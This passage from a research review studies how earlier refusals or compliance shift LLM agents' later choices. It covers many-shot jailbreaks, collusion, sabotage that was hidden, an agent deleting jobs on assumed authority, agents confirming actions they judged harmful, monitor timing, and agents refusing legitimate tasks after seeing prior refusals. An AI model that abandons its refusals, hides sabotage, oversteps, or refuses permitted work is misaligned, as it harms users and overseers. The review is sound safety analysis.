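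The benchmark experiment is a sharper test of whether a refusal's effect on later requests depends on its scope. If it does, models should comply with a smaller request less often after refusing a larger version of the same content than after refusing something else. Compliance was instead 9.5 points higher after the larger version, with an interval of 5.0 to 14.0. Part of that gap exists because models sometimes granted the larger request. In conversations where they refused it, the gap is smaller and not significant for any single model, but there is still no sign of the lower compliance that would be expected if scope mattered.

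The type of request may be a simpler explanation than consistency for most of the effect. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of them on every try. The models had no earlier refusal to be consistent with, so the type of request matters a great deal on its own.

A direct test would control the wording of the refusal. The office agent could decline to send a salary table either because "it contains salaries" or because "company files can't go to outside addresses". The user would then ask it to send a public brochure to the same address. If models keep to the scope of the reason they gave, they should refuse to send the brochure more often after the second reason than after the first.

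### Refusals that last and refusals that don't

Jordan cites an earlier study of multi-turn attacks in several languages, where the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal. This drop doesn't show that the first refusal caused the later ones, since a blatant request or strong safety training makes both likely.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received ten offers of a collusion tool in one conversation. In all 20 conversations per condition, Claude 4.5 refused every offer, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every one. Showing the models a list of their past decisions did not change their choices. A model that always refuses would do so with or without a precedent, so the experiment could not detect whether earlier decisions influenced later ones.

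Agents with tools can abandon a refusal within the same run. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports that several models tested on malicious tasks first refused in words, then later gathered information for the task or changed the system. The paper attributes this to the harness, which did not end the run after a refusal, so the model kept receiving the unfinished task and choosing another step. How long a refusal lasts therefore depends partly on the harness. In Codex, for example, a refusal written as a message to the user would end the agent loop.

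### Caution that spreads to legitimate requests

Earlier refusals can also make an agent refuse tasks it should do. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) measures this effect in seven open models by placing 0 to 20 examples of refusals in the context before giving the agent ordinary, legitimate tasks. The table shows how often the agent refused them.

| Model | No earlier refusals | 1 | 5 | 20 |
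|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 1.1% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7% | 18.1% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

A single earlier refusal had an effect of at most 2.4 points. Five refusals shifted the two Llama models by about nine points, while the larger Qwen3 and Gemma models changed little even after twenty. The agents had not made these refusals themselves, and the comparison is with an empty history, so some of the effect could come simply from having earlier turns.

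A history without any refusal can have the same result. In the test about rehiring Alex, Claude rarely followed the final instruction. *When History Overrides Intent* reports that without the earlier conversation, five of the six models, including Claude, wrote all 130 requested emails and announcements. Claude's reluctance came from the position it had helped to develop in the conversation, not from a standing objection to the request.

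### Whether the effect is symmetric

In the invented office example, an earlier violation raised the rate of sending the customer list from 6% to 18%, while an earlier refusal lowered it to 2%. The two effects were nearly equal in odds: the violation multiplied the odds by 3.4, and the refusal divided them by 3.1. The refusal lowered the rate by fewer percentage points because the agent seldom broke the rule to begin with. An agent almost always grants legitimate requests, so an earlier refusal can lower the rate at which it grants them far more than earlier compliance can raise it.

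Comparing the effects of earlier refusals and earlier compliance requires testing both before the same request. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, made a similar comparison for yes-or-no judgements instead of refusals. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements that were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Temkit reports that the mostly negative histories moved answers about 1.5 times as far as the mostly positive ones, and that five earlier judgements had as much effect as fifty. The evenly split histories moved answers by 10 points, almost as much as the mostly negative ones (11 points).

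Temkit interprets this as a shift towards "no", but the direction is doubtful. By the paper's own formula, the negative scores for the mostly negative and evenly split histories mean that "no" became less common. In a check of two small models' output probabilities on the code questions, the mostly negative histories also raised the probability of "yes". The study shows that a history of judgements shifts later ones, especially where the model was already unsure, but it doesn't establish which kind of history has the stronger effect.

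Tian and colleagues cite a more directly relevant study of requests for cybersecurity help, *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) by Yang, Hong and colleagues. They summarise it as finding that models' decisions shift after earlier refusals or acceptances of the same request. This establishes that both earlier refusals and earlier acceptances influence later decisions, but not that their effects are equally strong.

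### Long runs

No study found so far tracks an agent through a long run after its own refusal and measures how it treats legitimate requests many steps later. Jordan's conversations have only two turns, and the cold-start experiment uses prefilled examples.

The nearest evidence comes from *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control a humanoid robot through long sessions. As the battery ran down, some models remembered from earlier in the session that it was critical and refused commands without completing the required sensor checks. GPT-4o mini refused about 40 times per session without checking any sensors. Refusing was correct while the battery was low, but a model that refuses from memory will also refuse after someone charges the battery, unless something makes it check again.

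## Explanations of why earlier compliance lowers later refusal

One correct release of a lookalike item halved Nemotron-3.5's safe rate. Three harmful past actions had no measurable effect on four flagship models until the prompt included a sentence instructing them to stay consistent. An explanation of the precedent effect has to fit both results.

The model may copy the form of its earlier turns, or infer from them what kind of agent it is. The context may act like a small amount of fine-tuning. The model may be following a demand for consistency, or misapplying a rule to a similar case. Its willingness to comply may also not change, and the later compliance may come from the length of the context or from harm spread over many steps.

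### Copying earlier turns

A language model learns to continue text, so if its context is full of actions of one kind, another action of that kind becomes more likely, whether or not the earlier ones broke a rule. This effect should increase with the number of similar turns and be strongest when the new action has nearly the same form as the old ones.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this with four models from 2024 in a simulated investment fund. The agents' goal was to cut emissions, but they had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 steps before returning to it. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted. The researchers then altered the record of the profit phase to see which part of it mattered.

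| Change to the record | Effect on drift |
|---|---|
| One repeated token, as long as the original record | Much lower, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell its old stocks |
| Agent's turns and tool results replaced with random strings | Rose with the number of such turns |
| Record deleted, portfolio kept | No upward trend with a longer profit phase |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini continue each other's records | GPT-4o mini drifted less and Sonnet more, mostly not significant |

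The repeated token separates the goal from the decision by as much text as the real record did, so distance from the instructions explains little of the drift. Deleting the record helps with a question that Menon and colleagues left open, because it showed that in these older models the leftover stocks alone did not make recovery harder after a long profit phase.

The random-string test shows that models copy the form of their earlier turns, but not that they copy a goal. An agent that copies random strings can't call its tools, so it automatically gets the maximum drift score, which makes the test look like the best evidence for copying. Arike and colleagues call this result only suggestive because most of the correlations were not significant.

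Copying alone doesn't explain the results on refusals. Llama copied the label from Dai and Patel's example answers but still refused, and general copying accounted for only a small part of the effect in Tian and colleagues' swap experiments.

### Inferring what kind of agent it is

A model might instead treat the record as evidence. If an assistant has answered four harmful questions, it is probably the kind of assistant that answers them, and the model continues accordingly. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, turn this idea into a formula. They treat a safety-trained model as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode, and they use Bayes' rule to update the odds between the two modes after each example. In simplified notation:

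$$\log O_k = \log O_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log r_i$$

Here $O_0$ is the odds of the harmful mode before any examples, and $O_k$ is the odds after $k$ examples. Safety training lowers $O_0$ but never to zero. The ratio $r_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th example under the harmful mode divided by its probability under the safe mode, both given the examples before it.

Suppose the odds of the harmful mode start at 1 to 1,000, and each harmful step is four times as likely under the harmful mode as under the safe one. Each harmful step then multiplies the odds by 4.

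| Harmful steps | Odds of the harmful mode | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.064 | 6.0% |
| 4 | 0.256 | 20.4% |
| 5 | 1.024 | 50.6% |
| 6 | 4.096 | 80.4% |

A test would show a large drop in refusals after six harmful steps but almost none after one or two. Harmless steps make compliance less likely. If each one halves the odds of compliance, two of them after five harmful steps lower its probability from 50% to 20%.

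Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, using up to 12 harmful examples that contained manipulated text, images or both. Attacks on every model succeeded more often as the number of examples increased. With text, the success rate for GPT-5.4 was 10.8% with no examples, 29.2% with four, 35.7% with eight and 46.9% with twelve.

These figures don't fit the simplest version of the account, in which each example adds the same amount of evidence and so multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The first four examples multiplied the odds by 3.4, the next four by 1.3 and the last four by 1.6. Zhang and colleagues allow the harmful mode to fail sometimes, which flattens the curve, and subtract a term for overlap between similar examples. With enough freedom in these terms, the formula could fit almost any rising curve.

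Their results on mixed contexts support the account better. With two harmful and six benign examples, image attacks succeeded about as often as with no examples, and the two rates were within two points of each other in all seven models. One harmful example therefore had about as much influence as three benign ones. A model that was only copying the pattern "the assistant complies" would not produce this result. The benign examples may have included refusals, though, since Zhang and colleagues give refusals as an example of evidence for the safe mode.

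Varied examples also made attacks more successful. The success rate of text attacks on GPT-5.4 rose from 26.2% to 41.9% when eight harmful examples covered eight categories of harm instead of one. The inference account explains this because the model learns little new from a second example of the same kind.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether two modes exist by clustering the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B under different contexts, and found that two clusters fitted it better than one, three or four. This is weak support, because the clusters may reflect the kinds of context that the researchers supplied. Also, if each example carries a fixed amount of evidence, the sum in the formula is the same whatever the order of the examples, but order mattered a good deal in Dai and Patel's experiment.

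An agent could also draw conclusions about its situation rather than itself. It might infer from earlier approvals that the user has authority, as Claude Opus 5 seems to have done when it deleted 120 jobs. Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goal at the end of each run, and the models that drifted most also misstated the goal most often, usually as a blend of emissions and profit. This is consistent with the agents having inferred their goal from the record. But a model could also have read a record of profit-seeking at the end of the run and described its goal to match, without having inferred that goal before it acted.

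### The context as a small amount of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes a model's weights so that harmful answers become more likely. Some theoretical work suggests that reading examples in the context has a similar effect on the model's internal activity, although the weights stay the same and the effect lasts only as long as the context. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to many-shot jailbreaking.

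The researchers first mapped how two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, represent harmful and harmless prompts with no examples before them. They reduced the models' internal activity to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Harmful and harmless prompts occupied separate regions. The researchers then placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful question. With one example, the question stayed in the harmful region. It moved closer to the harmless region with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 it lay inside that region.

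To explain the drift, Chen and colleagues approximate the shift in the representation $Z$ of a question $x$ as

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\eta\, J(x)\,\bar{g}$$

where $J(x)$ describes how the representation changes when the weights change, $\bar{g}$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the weights, averaged over the harmful examples, and $\eta$ is a step size. The right side is what one small step of fine-tuning on those examples would do to the representation.

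The derivation is weaker than Chen and colleagues suggest. It assumes that the context acts like a fine-tuning step and works out the consequences, so it can't prove that assumption. The formula also averages over the examples, so sixteen examples of the same kind would shift the representation no further than one, unless $\eta$ grows with the number of examples. The growing drift that the researchers observed therefore does not follow from the formula as written.

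The measurements also lack a control with 16 harmless examples of the same length, so some of the drift may come from length or the conversation format. The success rates don't rise consistently with the number of examples. Across 32 to 256 examples, Llama's rate was highest with 64 examples, at 63.5%. Chen and colleagues also report 63.5% as the rate with 32 examples.

The effect of a counterexample also depends on its position, whereas an average over examples would not depend on their order. Adding a single example of a refusal reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama from 63.5% to 4.2% when it came last, after the harmful question, but only to 42.5% in the middle and 58.0% at the start. Copying the most recent turn explains this result at least as well.

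The drift, if real, is towards the region of harmless prompts, which suggests that the model no longer detects that the question is harmful. Tian and colleagues found no comparable loss after a single lookalike, although their probe detected a tag rather than harmfulness.

### Following a demand for consistency

A model may continue a harmful course because of an explicit instruction, like the sentence that Rodríguez Salgado added to the system prompt. It may also do so out of a habit learned from its training texts, in which people often defend and continue what they have begun.

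An explicit demand explains the flagship results well. The added sentence had little effect when the history was safe, and the harm scores also support this explanation. In the benchmark, an option that continues the harmful course scores 7 and one that escalates it scores 10. With the added sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a harmful option in 98 of 100 scenarios, and its average score was 6.81. This implies that it escalated in about 2 to 5 scenarios and continued the harmful course in its other harmful choices. The same calculation gives 7 to 12 escalations for GPT-5.5, 9 to 19 for GPT-5.4 and 12 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.7. The models mostly did what the sentence asked, although Rodríguez Salgado emphasises the escalations.

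A learned habit should also show up without the sentence, but it didn't in those four models. Such a habit could explain why Meincke and colleagues found that compliance rose after a smaller request, but there are other possible causes.

Tian and colleagues saw violations rise without any explicit demand for consistency, so such a demand can't be the whole explanation. Instructions also don't reliably outweigh the record of an agent's earlier actions. Arike and colleagues strengthened their system prompt by telling the agent that its assigned goal was its one and only goal. The stronger prompt greatly reduced drift when the pressure came from emails and news, but agents still drifted after a long phase of pursuing profit themselves.

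### Misapplying a rule to a similar case

A model may also follow the rule but misjudge which cases it covers. The office agent learns that the legal department has cleared one confidential file for release and treats the next confidential file as cleared too. If this is the cause, one exception should be enough to produce the error, and the error should depend heavily on how similar the two cases are. Telling the agent that the second file is still restricted should remove the error.

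The results in small guard models fit all of these explanations. One lookalike was nearly enough to produce the effect, close resemblance mattered, and writing out each item's status removed most of the effect.

Tian and colleagues rewrote the record so that someone else appeared to have handled the lookalike. This removed the effect in six of the seven models they tested, although the result did not carry over to new kinds of task. If the guard had only confused two similar files, it should have made the same mistake no matter who released the first one. In most of these models, then, the guard's own action also seems to matter, which suggests some copying or consistency in addition to the misjudgment. Tian and colleagues leave open whether the guard responds to the rule that the two items share or only to their similar appearance.

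Misapplied rules can't explain many-shot jailbreaking. No one in those prompts had lifted a restriction, and a question about explosives is not a borderline case of a question about fraud.

### Length and scattered harm

The length of the context can change whether an agent refuses, even if the agent has never complied with anything. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of unrelated text to the harmful and harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents with tools. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

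| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | High throughout | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

The abstract gives Grok's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10%, but the results section describes it as half its starting level, or about 40%. Either way, length alone changed refusal rates by tens of percentage points, and the direction differed between models.

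Grok refused less often but did no more harm, because it also became unable to complete the harmful tasks. Some of the refusals may have come from safety filters in the outside services that Hadeliya and colleagues used to access the models. Random tokens are also a poor substitute for an agent's record.

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) makes a stronger case that context length weakens refusals. In its tests, attack success depended mainly on the length of the context, not the number of examples, and rose sharply near 131,000 tokens. Including more examples in a context of the same length changed only the point at which the rise began. But Anil and colleagues found that long prompts full of examples about discrimination did not produce compliance on deception. Length may weaken refusals mostly in very long contexts, and the content of the examples may still determine which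 refusals weaken.

Length can't explain the results of Dai and Patel, who kept the number of examples the same, or those of Tian and colleagues, who compared two queues that differ in one item.

When harm is spread across several steps, an agent can also comply without becoming more willing to do harm, because no single step looks harmful. If that is the only reason it complies, the effect should disappear when the user states the overall goal.

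### Where the predictions differ

The table lists what each account predicts, based on the mechanisms described above. Most of these predictions have not been tested against each other.

| Account | More earlier steps | Similarity of the cases | Who took the earlier step | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Steady rise | Similar form matters most | No difference if the text looks the same | Weak effect |
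| Inference | Slow start, steep rise, then a plateau | Varied cases count for more | The agent's own steps count for more | A clear statement about the situation can outweigh the record |
| Implicit fine-tuning | Steady rise | Similar examples have more effect | No difference | Weak effect |
| Consistency | The main pattern in the record decides | Any case that fits the same strategy | The agent's own steps count for more | Very strong effect |
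| Misapplied rule | One is enough | Essential | No difference | Stating the item's status helps most |
| Length or scattered harm | Only through added length or missing pieces | No effect | No difference | Stating the overall goal exposes scattered harm |

No single explanation in the table fits all the evidence. In many-shot jailbreaking, compliance keeps rising as examples are added, and varied examples work best. With lookalike requests, one example is nearly enough, and it works best when it closely resembles the later request. The two effects probably have different causes. Accumulating evidence, copying or representational drift would explain the many-shot results, and a misapplied rule would explain most of the lookalike results.

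Several accounts can be true at once because they describe different things. Inference describes what the model computes, and implicit fine-tuning describes how its internal activity changes as it does so. Suppose the log-odds of complying depend on the representation through fixed weights $w$, and each example shifts the representation by $\Delta Z_i$. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{comply})}{P(\text{refuse})} = w \cdot Z_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w \cdot \Delta Z_i$$

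where $Z_0$ is the representation without examples. This has the same form as the Bayesian formula, with $w \cdot Z_0$ in place of the prior odds and each shift in place of a piece of evidence. Counting examples could never separate the two.

Copying and a demand for consistency are easier to tell apart. An agent that copies should repeat a harmful action even under a neutral prompt, while an explicit demand should matter only when it is present. The four flagship models behaved as the consistency account predicts, and the small guards did not. Misapplied rules and scattered harm are also easier to tell apart. Both involve a mistake about what is allowed, but an agent can misapply a rule only if an earlier case resembles the new one, while scattered harm requires only that the agent fail to see the whole task.

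### An experiment that would separate them

An experimenter could ask the office agent to email the customer list to an outsider, which is forbidden, after each of five different histories of equal length. The control history would contain eight neutral steps that use other tools.

| History before the forbidden request | Accounts that predict a clear rise over the control |
|---|---|
| Eight emails with public brochures | Copying |
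| One confidential file sent with written permission, and seven neutral steps | Misapplied rule |
| Eight forbidden actions of different kinds, none of them an email | Inference, implicit fine-tuning |
| Eight confidential files emailed without permission | Copying, inference, implicit fine-tuning |

If a demand for consistency caused the rise, the rise would appear mainly in the last two histories, and if the demand had to be explicit, only when the prompt stated it. Running every history with and without a sentence stating the demand would test this explanation too. If length were the cause, the histories would not differ. In half of the runs, the earlier steps could be recorded as the work of another agent with the same role. If the rise after the permitted file remained in those runs, the agent would be misreading the rule, and if it disappeared, the agent's own action would be the cause.

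These histories still can't separate inference from implicit fine-tuning. To separate them, a researcher would fine-tune a copy of the model on the eight forbidden actions and compare the resulting shift in its internal activity with the shift caused by having the same actions in the context. If implicit fine-tuning is the explanation, the two shifts should point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues give a theoretical argument for this match.

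The behavioural part is feasible. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% with 80% power takes about 680 independent runs per history, or 3,400 for each model under one prompt. Most of the effort would go into writing enough different scenarios.

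## Whether reasoning before each step resists precedent

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before it answers or acts, which could weaken the precedent effect. In the trace, the model can restate the rule, check whether it covers the present case and decide again, instead of producing its next action straight from the context, where an earlier step is easy to copy. Before step 9, for example, the office agent might write that the customer list is confidential and that the salary table should not have gone out at step 3 either.

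However, the model writes its reasoning trace from a context that includes its earlier compliance, so that precedent can shape the reasoning meant to judge it. The model may then write reasons to keep complying. Where the harness keeps earlier traces in the context, as Codex does, a justification written at step 3 may also act as a further precedent at step 9.

Some developers train models to use the reasoning trace for safety. In deliberative alignment, a model first learns from examples to recall written safety rules and reason about how they apply to a request. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a judge model that takes safety into account scores its answers. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), GPT-OSS-20B had this training. The other three models in the study learned to reason by imitating larger models and had no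 comparable safety training.

### When the decision forms

If reasoning lets a model judge a request afresh, its decision should remain open while it reasons. Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, had each model write five reasoning traces per request, and sampled five answers from each trace. Answers from the same trace agreed far more than answers from different traces for the same request, so the trace a model happened to write helped determine whether it refused.

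The researchers then took the 32 requests for which the trace mattered most, cut each trace after every sentence, and had the model rewrite the rest ten times from each cut. The first sentence often settled the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while the outcome settled more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. For a request for instructions on identity theft, the answers scored 0.98 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1 when the trace opened with the model trying to work out how someone might commit it, and 0.00 when the trace opened with the model noting that someone was asking how to commit it.

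These were single requests, but the example suggests how a precedent could influence an agent even when it reasons before each step. An agent halfway through a task usually starts its trace by working out the next step, which is closer to the first opening than to the second. If earlier compliance makes that kind of opening more likely, the model may have mostly decided before it considers whether to refuse.

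Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for the decision even earlier. In four open models, they trained a linear probe on the model's internal activity at the first token of the trace. The probe predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. They also cut traces at various points and sampled eight answers from each. If a share $q$ of those answers are refusals, their measure of how open the outcome still is equals

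$$4q(1-q)$$

averaged over traces. It is 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely and 0 when all the answers agree. After the first 20% of the trace, it was already below 0.2 in every model. If all the traces were equally open, that would mean that at least about 94 answers in 100 went the same way.

Many reasoning traces seemed undecided, moving back and forth between reasons to refuse and reasons to comply, but at about 74% of these changes of direction the model already had at least a 95% chance of giving one kind of answer.

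The two studies seem to disagree about whether the trace matters because they measured different things. A probe can score well across thousands of requests because models nearly always refuse some of them and nearly always answer others. The trace could still determine whether a model refuses a borderline request. In both studies, a model seldom reversed course once it was well into its trace.

Models can take longer to choose an action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. At many points in each reasoning trace, they forced the model to choose one of the four directions immediately and recorded the probability of each. The action the model finally took had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 in the last quarter. The model's preferred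 action switched six times on average, and in the median trace it stopped changing 49% of the way through.

Okcu and colleagues found 753 decisions in which the model explicitly wrote its choice in its reasoning trace. In all but one, its preference had already settled, typically about 520 tokens earlier. A monitor that waits for the agent to announce a forbidden action in its reasoning may therefore catch it well after the agent has made the choice.

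The model received no earlier moves in this task, so these figures show how it decides without precedent. They may also differ from the safety results because navigating a maze takes more reasoning than recognising a harmful request.

In a test more relevant to precedent, Okcu and colleagues added one sentence to the trace stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched its preference every time its leading action had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. A claim that another action is correct can therefore override a nearly settled decision. However, this sentence was in the current trace, and a justification from several steps back could have much less influence.

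### When reasoning makes refusals less likely

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning can suppress a model's safety judgement. They tested three small DeepSeek models on jailbreak prompts with reasoning on and off. The models were much safer with reasoning off, and they conclude that safety gets worse only once a model starts to reason.

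*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) gives figures for a similar comparison in another model family, in which a classifier judged the answers to 2,000 harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

The rise is clear in two models and close to sampling error in the third. It is also modest for models that answered about a third of the harmful requests when they did not reason first.

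Reasoning doesn't have this effect in every model. When Ri and colleagues turned reasoning on, 70% to 97% of requests kept the same majority outcome. Among those that changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning moved towards complying with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B moved towards refusing both. No model got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Deliberative alignment may explain why GPT-OSS-20B moved towards refusal, but one model isn't enough to establish that.

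Chen and colleagues responded by training models to decide whether to refuse before they reason. In the smallest DeepSeek model, the refusal rate rose from 34.0% to 94.6% on harmful requests and from 4.0% to 11.4% on harmless ones. This approach suits plainly harmful requests, but an agent often can't tell whether a step is harmful until it has reasoned about how the step connects to something it read earlier.

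What the model reasons about also matters. Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to make explicit safety checks as it worked and compared it with a version that had only a general thinking block. Both versions could call a tool to refuse. On AgentHarm, the version with explicit checks refused 87% of harmful tasks and the other refused 59%. Their harm scores were much closer, at 0.09 and 0.12. The version without explicit checks also did worse on harmless tasks, so it may have attempted more harmful tasks but failed to finish them.

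### Judging an action wrong and taking it anyway

A correct judgement in the trace doesn't guarantee a correct action. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each harmful task, a fact about a person on one page makes it harmful to confirm an action on another page. Each harmful task also has a matching harmless version. The researchers recorded what the agents did and also asked them whether to go ahead or stop.

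| | Said stop on harmful tasks | Said stop on harmless twins |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 62–73% | 38–44% |
| With reasoning | 90–97% | 9–15% |

Reasoning greatly improved the judgement. In 98.8% of harmful runs without reasoning, the agents never mentioned the important fact. When they reasoned, they often stated the conflict in their traces and then confirmed the action anyway. Asking for the judgement lowered the rate of harmful confirmations by only 11.5 percentage points with reasoning on and 5.3 with reasoning off.

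A model can mention the conflict in its reasoning without having weighed it, since its written reasoning need not reflect what drives its actions. The result still weakens the case that reasoning protects against precedent, because these agents overrode their own judgement even without an earlier violation to imitate.

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen and colleagues measured how often three open models prefer a tool call that they correctly judge to be forbidden. Each model scored a fixed set of possible tool calls in 60 test cases where the call would work but a stated policy forbade it. Gemma3-27B did this in all 60 cases, Mistral-Small-3.2 in 35 and Qwen3-32B in 16. The models did not carry out the calls, and the rates might differ if they could choose their actions freely.

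Pushing a model's internal state towards BLOCK barely changed which action it preferred, but writing the verdict BLOCK in the prompt strongly shifted the preference in all three models. Okcu and colleagues saw a similar contrast in the grid. One sentence often redirected the model, while steering its internal activity produced the intended action 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random change did.

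If written text influences the next action this much, a written verdict can push a model toward either refusing or complying. Writing BLOCK just before acting may make a model more likely to hold back, while the ALLOWED verdicts that the guards wrote in Tian and colleagues' experiment may have made later releases more likely. Neither experiment measured how long a verdict's influence lasts.

Habits from training may produce the same gap. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested agents on a chess variant with the same notation as ordinary chess but very different consequences for captures. The agents identified unsafe moves and played them anyway.

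### Recovering within one answer

A model can also start reasoning towards a harmful answer and then turn back, though this seems to be rare without help. According to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), most frontier models seldom write harmful reasoning, but when they do, the final answer tends to become more harmful too.

Training can make recovery more likely. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a separate guard model read each trace as the model wrote it. When the guard flagged a trace as unsafe, they cut it at the first unsafe point and saved the opening. The model later had to continue from that opening, and it earned a reward only if its final answer was safe and, for harmless requests, not a refusal.

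The next table gives the share of jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark that the models handled safely. The middle column is for an earlier method that uses a fixed set of unsafe openings instead of the model's own.

| Model | Before training | Fixed unsafe openings | The model's own unsafe openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
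| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

Some of the training prompts came from the same source as this benchmark, although they were plain requests rather than jailbreaks. On Fortress, which supplied no training prompts, the trained models handled 77–88% safely, up from 48–50%. They still answered nearly all harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues found that models recovered much less often from traces in which an attacker had made the request seem less serious one step at a time. The two DeepSeek models never recovered from these traces before training, and recovered 23.5% and 37% of the time afterwards. These traces are closer to what an agent faces after a misleading precedent, because the reasoning that leads to the violation can look legitimate throughout.

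Inserting a short phrase can also steer unsafe reasoning back to safety. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, a method in which a monitor scores each reasoning step for safety. If the score is too low, the system rejects the step and inserts "Wait, think safely". The researchers tested SafeThink on six open models that handle both images and text. The success rate of attacks on R1-Onevision fell from 69.07% to 5.65% on one benchmark, and on LlamaV-o1 it fell from 63.33% to 5.74% on another. Accuracy on a maths test barely changed, from 65.20% to 65.00%.

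Inserting the phrase during the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough, which agrees with the evidence that the start of a trace largely decides the outcome. The wording also mattered, as phrases such as "Wait, think again" did not raise the reasoning above the safety threshold. Sampling up to 20 alternative steps and keeping the safest did not do so either. More reasoning alone was not enough for these models, because their reasoning under attack rarely became safe. Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using 500 samples from the same four benchmarks they later tested on, so it may work less well on other attacks.

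### Recovering after bad actions in earlier steps

A model that changes course within one answer has not acted yet, so it can drop the plan without having to undo anything. An agent that reconsiders at step 9 may already have sent a file at step 3. Its record contains completed actions and their results, which it may need to report or undo to recover fully. A monitor like the one in SafeThink may also find nothing to flag, because a trace with a false claim that a manager approved the refund still looks safe.

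How much a long run gives an agent the chance to recover depends on whether it really judges each step afresh. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 20% chance at each step of noticing an earlier violation. If these chances are independent, the probability that it notices within ten steps is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$$

An agent that reasons before each step might have a 20% chance of noticing a problem at each step. If its reasoning traces are independent, it will probably notice eventually. If every later trace follows the first one's conclusion, the agent notices at once in 20% of runs and never in the other 80%. A test that records only the next step after a bad history can't distinguish these cases, because the chance per step is the same in both.

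Whether an agent's later reasoning follows its earlier reasoning depends partly on what stays in the context. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) measures how deleting earlier reasoning affects performance on long tasks unrelated to safety. Agents scored 0.872 with all their earlier reasoning in the context and did just as well with only the latest. Deleting only the latest lowered the score to 0.760, and deleting all of it lowered the score to 0.675. Agents therefore use their earlier reasoning, especially the most recent. If justifications carry over in the same way, the one from the step just before a forbidden request would matter most, but these tests didn't include any forbidden actions.

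Few experiments have given models the same bad history with reasoning on and off. Rodríguez Salgado tested the GPT-5 and Anthropic models on HistoryAnchor-100 with reasoning off, and leaves open whether reasoning would strengthen or weaken the effect. In UK AISI's sabotage test, Mythos Preview often reasoned about continuing the sabotage and then hid it, which shows only that reasoning doesn't guarantee recovery.

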